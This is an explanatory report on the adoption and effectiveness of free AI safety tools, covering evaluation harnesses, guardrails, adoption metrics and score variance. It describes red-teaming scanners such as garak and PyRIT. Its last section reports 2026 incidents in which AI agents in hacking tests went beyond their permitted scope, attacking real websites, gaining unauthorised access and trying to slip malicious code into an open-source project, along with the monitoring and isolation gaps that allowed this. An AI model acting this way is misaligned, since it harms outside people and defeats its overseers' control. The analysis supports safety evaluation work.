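# Are freely released AI safety tools adopted, and do they work?

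## What are free AI safety tools, and when does one count as working?

Free AI safety tools are software, templates and frameworks that anyone may use without paying and that are designed to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Such harm includes a hiring model penalizing women and an AI agent (a model that runs commands and uses websites on its own) deleting a customer's files. Most of the tools belong to one of four kinds.

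An evaluation harness is software that runs a set of tests on a model, scores the answers and keeps the logs. One example is Inspect, from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). A guardrail is a check outside the model that inspects inputs, outputs or actions and can block, change or report them. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that only labels prompts and replies as safe or unsafe, and a developer runs it alongside the model that customers use.

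Model cards and risk frameworks are documents. A model card accompanies a published model and states its intended use, test results, limits and risks. Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, offers a template for one. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A risk framework sets out steps for an organisation to find, measure and manage the risks of its AI. A prominent example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute.

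Companies, governments, universities and charities all release such tools. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) covers 27 tools for "responsible AI", which includes fairness and transparency as well as safety. Fifteen came from industry, six from universities, three from civil society and three from mixed teams. The researchers chose the sample for variety, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

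Governments give tools away so that more people will test models. The UK government said in *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* that Inspect would make it easier for many kinds of groups to develop evaluations. Companies have more mixed motives. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI systems inside large firms, started a free project called asago with partners including Microsoft, NVIDIA and The Alan Turing Institute. It argued that no single organisation can or should do this work alone, because policies, models and regulations vary so much. It also complained that firms are slow to approve new agents. Red Hat has an obvious interest in faster approvals because it sells the platform underneath those agents.

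Red Hat's description of how a firm approves an AI agent shows that installing a tool is only a small part of the process. Staff write a policy, identify the risks it implies, and decide which risks apply to the agent and can be tested. They then build scenarios, run them, interpret the results, apply fixes and test again. Existing free tools help mainly with running the tests and applying the fixes, and people do the rest, often by hand.

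### Five conditions

For a safety tool to reduce harm, five things have to hold together:

1. An organisation has installed the tool.
2. The tool covers every route, meaning every way in which the model's output can reach a file, command, website or person.
3. It detects the problem.
4. Someone, or some other piece of software, acts on the result.
5. The action changes the outcome.

Suppose a bank puts a guardrail on its assistant's chat replies and later lets the assistant send emails, but nobody connects the guardrail to email. The software is still installed and detects harmful text as well as before, but a harmful email goes out. Alternatively, the guardrail might cover email but write its alerts to a log that nobody opens. Or it might block a dangerous answer, and the user might get the same answer from another company's model a minute later.

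Acting on a result is harder than it sounds, partly because people first have to interpret it correctly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which data scientists put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Organisations also lose track of what has gone wrong. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research showing that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

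Documents need a different version of the test, since a model card detects nothing by itself. A model card works when someone fills it in with real content and a person making a decision reads it and acts differently as a result, such as by choosing another model or not using this one for medical questions. A risk framework works when managers formally adopt it, staff learn what it requires, and a product changes or a launch is delayed as a result. Deng and colleagues found problems in the early steps. Teams are often unsure who owns the documentation and struggle to keep it current as the model changes, and some practitioners worry that it becomes a compliance exercise.

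Berman and colleagues borrow a related distinction from medicine and education. An efficacy study tests whether a tool *can* work, usually in a laboratory. An effectiveness study tests whether it makes a difference when people use it in their jobs, compared with what would have happened without it. A benchmark detection rate measures efficacy, and only for the third condition.

### An invented example

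The numbers here are made up. Take 100 organisations that each face the same number of harmful cases. Sixty of them install a guardrail, and half of those, thirty, cover every route. The guardrail catches 80% of cases, and staff act on 70% of its alerts. The share of harmful cases prevented is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.168, or 16.8%.

A buyer sees the 80% detection rate on the product page. Raising that rate to 95% would lift the result only to about 20%, while raising the share of installers with full coverage from 50% to 90% would lift it to about 30%.

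This calculation assumes that every action works. If a quarter of them fail, the figure drops to 12.6%. The calculation also treats an organisation with one open route as having no protection at all. That is about right against an attacker who looks for the gap, but too pessimistic about accidents, some of which will happen on a route that the guardrail covers.

The larger problem is that multiplying the four rates is correct only if an organisation's position on one is unrelated to its position on the others, which seems unlikely. Berman and colleagues point out that company size and internal structure may affect whether a tool does any good, because small firms may have nobody responsible for it. Suppose the thirty organisations with full coverage are the well-staffed ones and act on 95% of alerts, while the other thirty installers act on 45%. The average across installers is still 70%,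 but prevention rises to 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 22.8%. Suppose instead that covering every route produces so many alerts that staff start ignoring them, so the fully covered organisations act on only 45% and the other installers on 95%. The averages are unchanged, but prevention falls to 10.8%.

The harmful cases may also be unevenly spread across organisations. If the forty organisations without the tool have 60% of them, the tool prevents 11.2% of all harmful cases at the original rates.

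The formula still holds if each rate is conditional on the earlier steps. The probability of prevention equals the probability of installation, times the probability of full coverage given installation, times the probability of detection given both, and so on. But almost nobody measures those conditional rates. A published detection rate describes a test set, and the cases that reach a particular company's guardrail may be easier or much harder. Comparing firms with and without a tool can also mislead, because the firms that have it may employ more safety staff and would have had fewer incidents anyway.

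### Measures of adoption

Installation is the easiest condition for outsiders to measure, but even for this they rely on indirect evidence. Berman and colleagues wanted to sample widely used tools but found no public usage figures, such as monthly users, so they relied on academic citations, copies of the code and signs of industry use. They found no evidence of use for seven of their 27 tools.

**Downloads** record how many times a file left a server. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the public store for software in Python, the language of most AI tools. It does not display download counts on its pages, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* describes them as "highly inaccurate". Installing a package from a copy already saved on the computer does not add to the count. Automated builds inflate it, because a server may rebuild the whole project and download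 every package again each time a programmer changes a line, so one busy team can look like hundreds of users. PyPI Stats, a site that republishes the figures, notes that its counts may include these builds.

Mirrors, which are private or regional copies of the store, distort the figures further. A separate site, also called PyPI Stats, suggests that they hide downloads of common packages and inflate those of uncommon ones. A specialised safety tool's count is therefore more likely to be inflated. The Python guide's own example shows some of this distortion. The testing library pytest had 26.2 million downloads in 30 days, of which 24.3 million went through the standard installer. Even the smaller figure counts people and build servers together.

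**Stars** are bookmarks or marks of approval on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. They measure attention, and people can buy them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then went quiet, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects within a short time. It identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars across 18,617 projects. Most promoted short-lived malware, but some promoted AI projects.

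Genuine stars can also be misleading. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, compared 15 prominent frameworks for building AI agents. One of them, AutoGPT, gained 111,967 stars in one month of 2023 after demonstrations spread on social media, but it has only about 9 code contributors per 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for its rival LangChain. Contributors are a better sign of commitment, though many people use a tool for years without contributing code. Stars can also understate the use of a good guardrail, because it is a technical library that works in the background. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) points out that such libraries may have many downloads and few stars.

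**Dependent projects** are other pieces of software that list the tool as something they need. This is closer to use, since somebody had to write the tool's name into a file. In *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019), a study of npm, the main store for JavaScript packages, 27% of packages had no direct dependents and 62% appeared in no outside code repository. Counting indirect dependents inflates the number. If a popular chatbot kit bundles a safety filter, every project that uses the kit becomes an indirect dependent of the filter, even if its developers never switch the filter on. *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022), also about npm, left indirect dependents out because they do not show how often a developer chose a package. Dependent counts also miss private company code, where much of the use probably happens.

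**Surveys** can reach inside companies, but they record what people say they do. The best evidence on the gap comes from computer security and programming:

- In *Evaluating the Information Security Awareness of Smartphone Users* (2019), 35% of the people who said they always lock their phone screen used no lock at all.
- Professionals do little better. Of 55 IT workers in *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022) who said that a website certificate's expiry affected their trust in it, 36 had actually inspected the certificate.
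- A field study of 416 software engineers, whose abstract appears in It Will Never Work in Theory's *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs* (2016), monitored their work for five months. They thought they spent half their time on testing. They spent a quarter.

None of these studies concerned AI safety tools, but the same mechanism probably applies to them. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) followed 122 people for six weeks and found that survey answers matched behaviour mostly for specific, regular actions. Security is rarely anyone's main task, and running a safety check isn't the main task of most developers either. Badly worded questions make survey answers even less accurate. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in one software organisation, included a question about AI policy that offered the answer "Yes, and follows it"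 but no option for people who knew the policy and ignored it.

**Code inspection** means reading a project's files to see whether the tool is there and how its developers have set it up. It is the only one of the five measures that provides much information about coverage. However, a guardrail's settings file shows only that someone started setting the guardrail up, not whether it is running today. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) faced a similar limit when it searched public project histories for signs that AI agents had helped to fix security flaws. It found direct attribution to agents for 448 published security advisories. For another 21, it found only files showing that the project had begun to configure an agent, and it excluded these from its count of agent-written fixes.

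### What researchers have evaluated

Even a good measure of adoption covers only one of the five conditions. Berman and colleagues studied how the makers of responsible AI tools test whether the tools do any good. They collected 243 tools from earlier reviews and a keyword search of a large computing library in late 2022. They removed those that were unavailable, too abstract or off topic, then picked 27 of the remaining 145 that varied in type, maker and stage of development. They read 37 publications about the 27 tools and grouped what they found into themes.

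Nearly all the evaluations tested usability, meaning whether a tool was easy to use and fitted existing routines. Researchers watched people try the tool, interviewed them or ran a workshop. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed whether a tool was effective, and two of those were early evaluations of workshop guides, one in a classroom and one in a series of pilot sessions. Participants usually worked alone on public datasets, without deadlines or a manager they had to persuade. Someone who easily fills in a documentation template in such a session may never have time to do it at work.

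The sample was chosen for variety, so four in 37 should not be read as the rate for the whole field. The search also ended within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, before most of today's guardrails existed. The researchers excluded 17 high-level frameworks and sets of principles, so their finding applies much more to software toolkits and documentation templates than to risk frameworks.

More recent evidence has not closed the gap. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI in industry. They conclude that adoption has grown. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of the free toolkits, but since 2023 many report using them, along with model cards and the NIST framework. Most of the evidence for this growth is self-reported in interviews, which 106 of the studies used. Only two studies ran a controlled experiment.

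AI-assisted programming shows a similar pattern, with more exact counts. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews writing on the practice of describing a program in plain language and letting a model write the code, often without reading it line by line. The researchers searched in October 2025 and again in September 2026 for sources published between January 2022 and 9 September 2026. Because much of what is known about the practice is published outside academic journals, they searched the web, YouTube and social media as well as five research databases. They scored each source for quality and kept 266, of which 76 were peer-reviewed. For each safeguard a source mentioned, they recorded whether the source recommended it, described it in use or evaluated it with evidence. A second author checked the coding. The two coders agreed only moderately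 on outcomes before resolving their differences, so the totals should be treated as approximate.

They recorded 272 safeguard items, each consisting of one source discussing one safeguard. The source only recommended the safeguard in 149 items, described it in use in 85, and evaluated it in 38 (14%). Of those 38 evaluations, 16 found a benefit, 8 found a mixed result, and 4 found that the safeguard fell short, as when generated code passed its functional tests but still had security holes. The other 10 reported no separate result for the safeguard. Some of the 16 favourable results are also hard to interpret because they concern a whole product in which the safeguard was one part. Almost all the evaluations dealt with automated testing or human review. Only one dealt with sandboxing, which means running the model's code in an isolated environment so that it cannot affect other systems.

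## Who uses the free evaluation harnesses?

An evaluation harness replaces the separate scripts that researchers once wrote for each test. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, now one of the best-known harnesses, in May 2024.

### How a harness runs a test

The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* uses a version of the Sally-Anne test, a psychological test of whether someone can work out what another person believes. The test's dataset is a table in which each row holds a question and the expected answer. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the expected answer is "pantry".

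A chain of steps called solvers then turns the row into a prompt and gets an answer. In the example, the first solver adds an instruction to reason step by step, the second sends the prompt to the model, and the third has the model criticise its own answer. The evaluator names the model in the command, so the same test runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google without changes to its code.

Next, a scorer compares the answer with the expected one. For a multiple-choice question, matching the text is enough. A free-form answer such as "she'd check the pantry first" can be correct without exactly matching the expected answer, "pantry", so the example has a model do the marking. Finally, Inspect saves a log, which a person can read question by question in a viewer.

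Tests of agents add tools and an isolated sandbox for the model's code. Tools are functions the model can call, for example to run a command, edit a file or search the web. If the task is to fix a bug, the model might read the files, change one, run the program, get an error and try again, perhaps for dozens of turns. The scorer then checks whether the program works. Inspect also lets the evaluator require approval for certain tool calls. People have to set all of this up correctly, and even at well-equipped organisations, some tests reached real outside systems in 2026.

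Other harnesses are built for red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* has more than 190 "probes", which send prompts written to provoke particular failures, such as leaking private data. A detector then checks each reply for the failure. Garak collects five replies to every prompt by default, which helps because a model that refuses four times may comply the fifth time. Microsoft's own red team built *PyRIT*, which can also spread an attack over several turns and adapt it to the replies. Both tools can test a finished application as well as a model on its own.

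### The evidence on Inspect

The fullest account of who uses Inspect comes from its maker, the UK AI Security Institute. In a June 2026 blog post, *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the institute named Apollo Research and METR as outside organisations that had adopted it, and said that other government institutions had too, without naming them. It also reported more than 240 contributors to the code and over 200 ready-made tests in a companion library, Inspect Evals.

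Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is the best-documented case because it already had a working alternative, its own framework, on which it had run tens of thousands of test samples. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it listed the drawbacks of switching. Moving the old tests might take weeks, and Apollo would lose control over design decisions and have to wait for outsiders to add the features it needed. But it wanted to stop duplicating work, and had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used different software. It was also impressed that Inspect's developers answered complex questions within minutes or hours. After a three-month trial, Apollo decided to build all its new tests in Inspect.

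The institute's summary of this decision is a little too generous to Inspect. The institute says Apollo cited features "which would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure sandboxes for agents, but Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to gain those features.

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect. This is stronger evidence of adoption than the endorsement in the institute's own blog post, where a member of METR's technical staff called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations.

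Arcadia Impact maintains the test library under contract to the UK institute. Its 2025 funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, names more of the library's users, including METR, the research institute RAND, and CAISI, the US government's counterpart to the UK institute. According to one of the UK institute's staff, CAISI also based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking skill, on the library's copy. These organisations belong to a small circle, and one of the appeal's donors was Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive.

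Arcadia needed to show that people used the library, but it also reported their complaints. Six staff members at the UK institute and two at CAISI had sent it detailed feedback. The problems Arcadia identified from this feedback included tests that crashed and tests that failed silently, for instance because of a misconfigured tool. A finished run and a tidy log therefore don't guarantee a valid test, and users ran their own checks before trusting a result. People rarely write detailed complaints about software they don't use, so this feedback is better evidence of real use than the testimonials.

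Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes scores for many models, posts the log of each of its runs in Inspect's viewer. Anyone can read the logs and confirm that Epoch AI uses Inspect, without relying on an endorsement.

Download counts are also independent, though automated builds inflate them. pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* showed 115.5 million downloads by September 2026, including about 24 million in the latest 90 days but only 3.7 million in the latest 30. The monthly rate had therefore fallen from about 10 million to under 4 million. Nearly two-thirds of Inspect's users probably didn't leave within a few weeks, but a few large automated systems could easily cause such a drop. The test library had far fewer downloads, about 456,000 a month in May 2026, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*.

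### Uptake of the other harnesses

The oldest of the main rivals is lm-evaluation-harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. It runs standard benchmarks, many of which measure knowledge or reasoning and have little to do with safety. In *lm-eval*, EleutherAI claims that the harness is used in hundreds of papers and inside dozens of organisations, and names six of the organisations. The list is not current, since one of the six, BigScience, was a research project that ended in 2022. Spisak, Greco and colleagues printed the same six names in their report on a survey about 2024.

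NVIDIA's download page for garak and Microsoft's for PyRIT don't name any outside users, so the remaining evidence of use is their star and contributor counts. ecosyste.ms' *github.com/nvidia/garak* listed 28 code contributors to garak by September 2025, far fewer than the institute later counted for Inspect. The star counts in the table come from the same index and two other trackers, Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* and RepositoryStats' *Azure / PyRIT*.

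| Harness | GitHub stars | Counted by | Named users |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 9,961 (September 2025) | ecosyste.ms | NVIDIA, Cohere, BigScience, BigCode, Nous Research, Mosaic ML |
| lm-evaluation-harness, later count | 12,200 (April 2026) | Star History | As above |
| garak | 5,149 (September 2025) | ecosyste.ms | None on its download page |
| PyRIT | 2,246 (March 2025) | RepositoryStats | Microsoft's AI red team |
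| Inspect | 1,281 (August 2025) | ecosyste.ms | Apollo Research, METR, Epoch AI, CAISI, RAND |

In late summer 2025, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness had almost eight times as many stars as Inspect, but Inspect leads in downloads. depscope's *lm-eval* reports 387,619 downloads a week for EleutherAI's harness in June 2026, or about 1.7 million in 30 days, which is less than half of Inspect's figure for September. Neither ranking is very reliable, because EleutherAI's harness has been collecting stars since 2020 and Inspect's downloads vary too much from month to month.

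Users of Anthropic's Petri are even harder to count. Petri uses one model to question another in simulated conversations and a third to grade the transcripts. It runs on Inspect, so installing Petri usually means downloading Inspect too, which adds to Inspect's download total.

### Specialists and application developers

Good evidence supports the common view that specialist evaluators rely heavily on free evaluation harnesses. Apollo, METR and the UK institute build their main work on Inspect, and switching away would take them weeks or months. Companies that build products on top of models are commonly thought to use the harnesses only lightly.

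The second half of the claim is probably right too, but the evidence is weaker. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial tests remain rare in 157 open-source agent projects. The study could inspect only public files, so it would miss a developer who runs garak on a laptop before each release and never publishes the results.

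Spisak and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits, and received 110 responses, about half of them from large firms. Respondents rated the importance of safety at around 8 out of 10 but did not trust the existing benchmarks. They most often requested better safety tests, ahead of automated red teaming and better guardrails. This doesn't show that they avoided the free tools, since some may have tried them and found them inadequate. The alliance has its own safety group, led by Meta and IBM, so the respondents were probably more interested in safety than the average software company is.

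Running a harness also doesn't always mean running a safety test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests that work with Inspect, has more than 60 entries for coding alone, and most of them measure whether a model can write or repair software. A company could use Inspect every week to find the cheapest model that writes decent code without ever testing whether that model is safe.

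Application developers also have less use for the ready-made tests. A bank that launches a chatbot needs to know whether this chatbot, with its instructions and its access to accounts, will reveal one customer's balance to another. No general test library contains that question. Someone at the bank has to write the dataset, decide what counts as a failure and keep both up to date as the product changes. Many companies choose the cheaper option of relying on the model developer's published results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common, partly because it uses no computing time.

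### What developers report at release

That practice makes sense only if developers report enough. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A source scored 0 on a topic if it reported nothing, 1 if it mentioned the topic vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result but little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to make sense of the result.

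Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers built the samples. They found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a paper in the bias group was almost certain to contain a detailed test of bias, whereas a developer's report could score 0 on any topic it skipped. The developers' score is low even without the comparison, because an average below 1 means that a typical report offered less than a vague mention of a typical topic.

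Sensitive content received the most consistent attention. Interviewees said that firms worry about their reputations, and that hate speech is easier to define and measure than most other topics. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Among the larger developers, Google averaged 1.30 across the seven topics, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

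Reporting on environmental impact has fallen sharply. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 on this topic, and those released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Reporting on bias changed less steadily, falling from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025 and then recovering to 1.09 in the next. Some of these quarters include very few models (four in the 2022 quarter), so single figures can mislead, but the researchers also found declines between successive models from the same company.

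In interviews with ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models, one company employee said that evaluations are often run only if they help a product to sell, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Another said that firms leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". The sample is small, but these views fit the environmental figures well. Developers had shown in 2022 that they could report such costs, so a lack of methods or free software is unlikely to explain why they later didn't.

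The study covers dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons, in much less depth. Reuel and colleagues left out the joint test reports by the UK institute, METR and Apollo because those dealt with other subjects, and specialists most often use Inspect for those subjects. They also recorded the topic of each test but not the software used to run it, so their data can't show how often a published result came from a free harness. They measured how much each report disclosed, so a badly designed test could earn full marks if the report described it well.

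### Why two harnesses give different scores

Even a fully reported score depends on how someone ran the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticizes how readers compare headline numbers from "fundamentally different conditions". Its author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding test SWE-bench Verified.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how harnesses differ in running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. Each harness uses the same questions but adds its own instructions. EleutherAI's tells the model to think step by step and by default sets the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0. OpenAI's simple-evals sets it to 0.5 and tells the model to end with a line that reads "Answer:" followed by a letter. The code that OpenAI released with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, sets it to 1.0. The scoring code must then find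 the chosen letter in the reply. If it accepts only a line in a set format, a model that reasons correctly and ends with "so it must be C" gets no credit.

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The gap amounts to about 12 questions and was not statistically significant. With a true success rate of 77%, the standard error of a score on 198 questions is

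√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

Two runs could therefore easily differ by six points even if the underlying ability is the same. Epoch AI saw a similar spread when it repeated the test without changing anything.

For agents, the differences are too large to be chance. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and passes results back to it. One scaffold might offer a special tool for searching and editing code, while another offers only a command line. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix 500 real software bugs, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart with results from roughly 55% to 72% across three scaffolds. The standard error on 500 problems is only about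 2 points, so chance alone would almost never produce a 15-point gap.

Two versions of a test can differ even within one catalogue. The institute's list has two entries for DS-1000, a set of data science problems. The model writes an answer in one and works as an agent in the other. The list also includes RExBench, which comes with a comparison between the original and a converted version. The same model and agent software solved one task in all three runs of the converted version and in two of three runs of the original, a difference that could be luck with so few runs.

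The connection to a model can affect its score as much as the test does. Many evaluators reach open-weight models through hosting companies, and Epoch AI found that some of these returned errors or cut answers short. One connection to gpt-oss dropped the setting for how long the model should reason, so it performed the same at "low", "medium" and "high". In this experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong answers. On a test of hacking skill, the same rule would make a badly connected model look less capable and therefore safer. For the scores on its public results page, Epoch AI resolves the errors first, except in extreme cases.

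## Why did test environments fail in 2026 at organisations that had the tools?

A badly set up test can do worse damage than a misleading score. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face. In the other cases, the test machines already had internet access, so the agents did not need to escape.

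Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator gives the agent a fictional scenario and asks it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Models that the public can use come with classifiers, a kind of guardrail that blocks help with hacking. Evaluators often switch the classifiers off to see what the model can do without them. Preventing harm then depends almost entirely on how well the test environment is isolated.

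### An open connection that nobody had noticed

Irregular is a security firm that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. It tested Anthropic's Claude models on machines that both companies believed had no internet access, and Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had none. The machines were actually online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

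On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day, it had found six in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The earliest was in April. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

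Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure how likely Claude was to misuse an open connection, because most of Anthropic's hacking tests have no internet access. Estimating that likelihood would require dividing by the number of runs with a working connection.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts (step-by-step records of what a model did), and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. An initial scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.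 The new search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, although it can't show how many unknown cases such a search would miss.

All four incidents came from Irregular's tests, and OpenAI's models had used the same environment. Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had told Irregular. OpenAI (2026) describes the same combination, in which the connection was open but the models were told it was not. In one test, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real website. A shared name had also contributed to one of Anthropic's incidents.

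Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports a similar mistake at Meta, where a testing error gave one of the company's models internet access and the model then attacked another company.

In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to secure its own systems, temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Among other results, its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In terms of the five conditions for a working safety tool, Anthropic had installed good controls, but they didn't cover every route.

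### An open connection that AISI had chosen

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran 122 attempts at two simulated networks, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those attempts, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

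Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The ten runs with such actions were not independent failures, because some agents found and reused material that earlier agents had left online, and most of the activity traced back to a single agent.

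On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days before the alert. AISI had no monitor built to watch the test itself as it ran.

The agents' instructions also had gaps. OpenAI says that the prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. But nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but it doesn't think the error fully explains what happened, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs without it.

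### AISI's own advice

AISI had published guidance on this kind of decision almost a year earlier, in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025). It introduced three free add-ons for Inspect. One uses Docker Compose to run tests in containers (lightweight isolated environments) and is the easiest to start with. Another uses Kubernetes to simulate larger and more complicated systems. The third uses Proxmox to run virtual machines (complete simulated computers), and AISI recommends it for high-risk tests. By the time of publication, AISI had already helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's CAISI to adopt the tools.

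The toolkit came with a protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs. It divides isolation into three parts:

- **Tooling** limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code.
- **Host** isolation stops the model from escaping to the computer that runs the sandbox, or damaging it.
- **Network** isolation controls which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet.

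The three are separate choices, so a test can have excellent host isolation and no network isolation. That roughly describes the July incident. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of the virtual machines, but the agents could still reach strangers on the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the main principle in its Engineering Playbook, released on 18 June 2026, in which the section on isolation tells evaluators to match containment to the risk of the work. On 23 July, two days before the first unsanctioned action, an international network of government AI institutes announced its first guidance on good evaluation practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the network's members had showcased the Playbook at a meeting in Seoul.

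None of this means that Inspect or the toolkit failed. AISI mentions virtual machines in its account of the incident but names neither product. The machines may well have come from the toolkit, since AISI said in 2025 that it used every part of it. Even if they did, the software seems to have done what its users set it up to do. According to the institute's technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), internet access was deliberate and "not due to sandbox escape".

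AISI also had the means to restrict the connection. It says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Willison was surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network sandboxing, and thought attacks on real targets were entirely predictable once it had also switched off the classifiers.

There is a reasonable case for giving agents some internet access, because a test without tools that any human attacker could download may underestimate what the model can do. The developer might then release it with weak safeguards. In 2025, AISI listed the lack of internet access as a limitation of some existing sandboxes. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", although he thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Hobbhahn is not fully independent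 of AISI, because Apollo uses its software.

Limiting agents to a list of permitted download sites wouldn't have been enough. The list would almost certainly have included GitHub, where the agents approached real people. AISI would have needed to let agents download files from GitHub while preventing them from posting there.

### Setup, monitoring, old judgments or the models?

The case for blaming the setup is strongest at Irregular. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, because every attack depended on the open connection. Checking the connection before the tests began would also have taken little work compared with reviewing 481 million transcripts afterwards. But faulty setup explains less of what happened at AISI, where the connection worked as its staff intended.

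Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American. The timing supports his view. Each run at Irregular involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody who checked the logs a few times a day could have stepped in. AISI's staff needed only an hour to step in once they had an alert.

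Martin's claim is slightly too broad. AISI's general monitoring did eventually work, and Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, although it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. These tests lacked a live monitor built around the rules of the particular test. In one of the Irregular incidents, harmful material was online for only about an hour and still affected 15 outside systems. An alert for a person to read later would have come too late, so the monitor needs to block the action before it happens.

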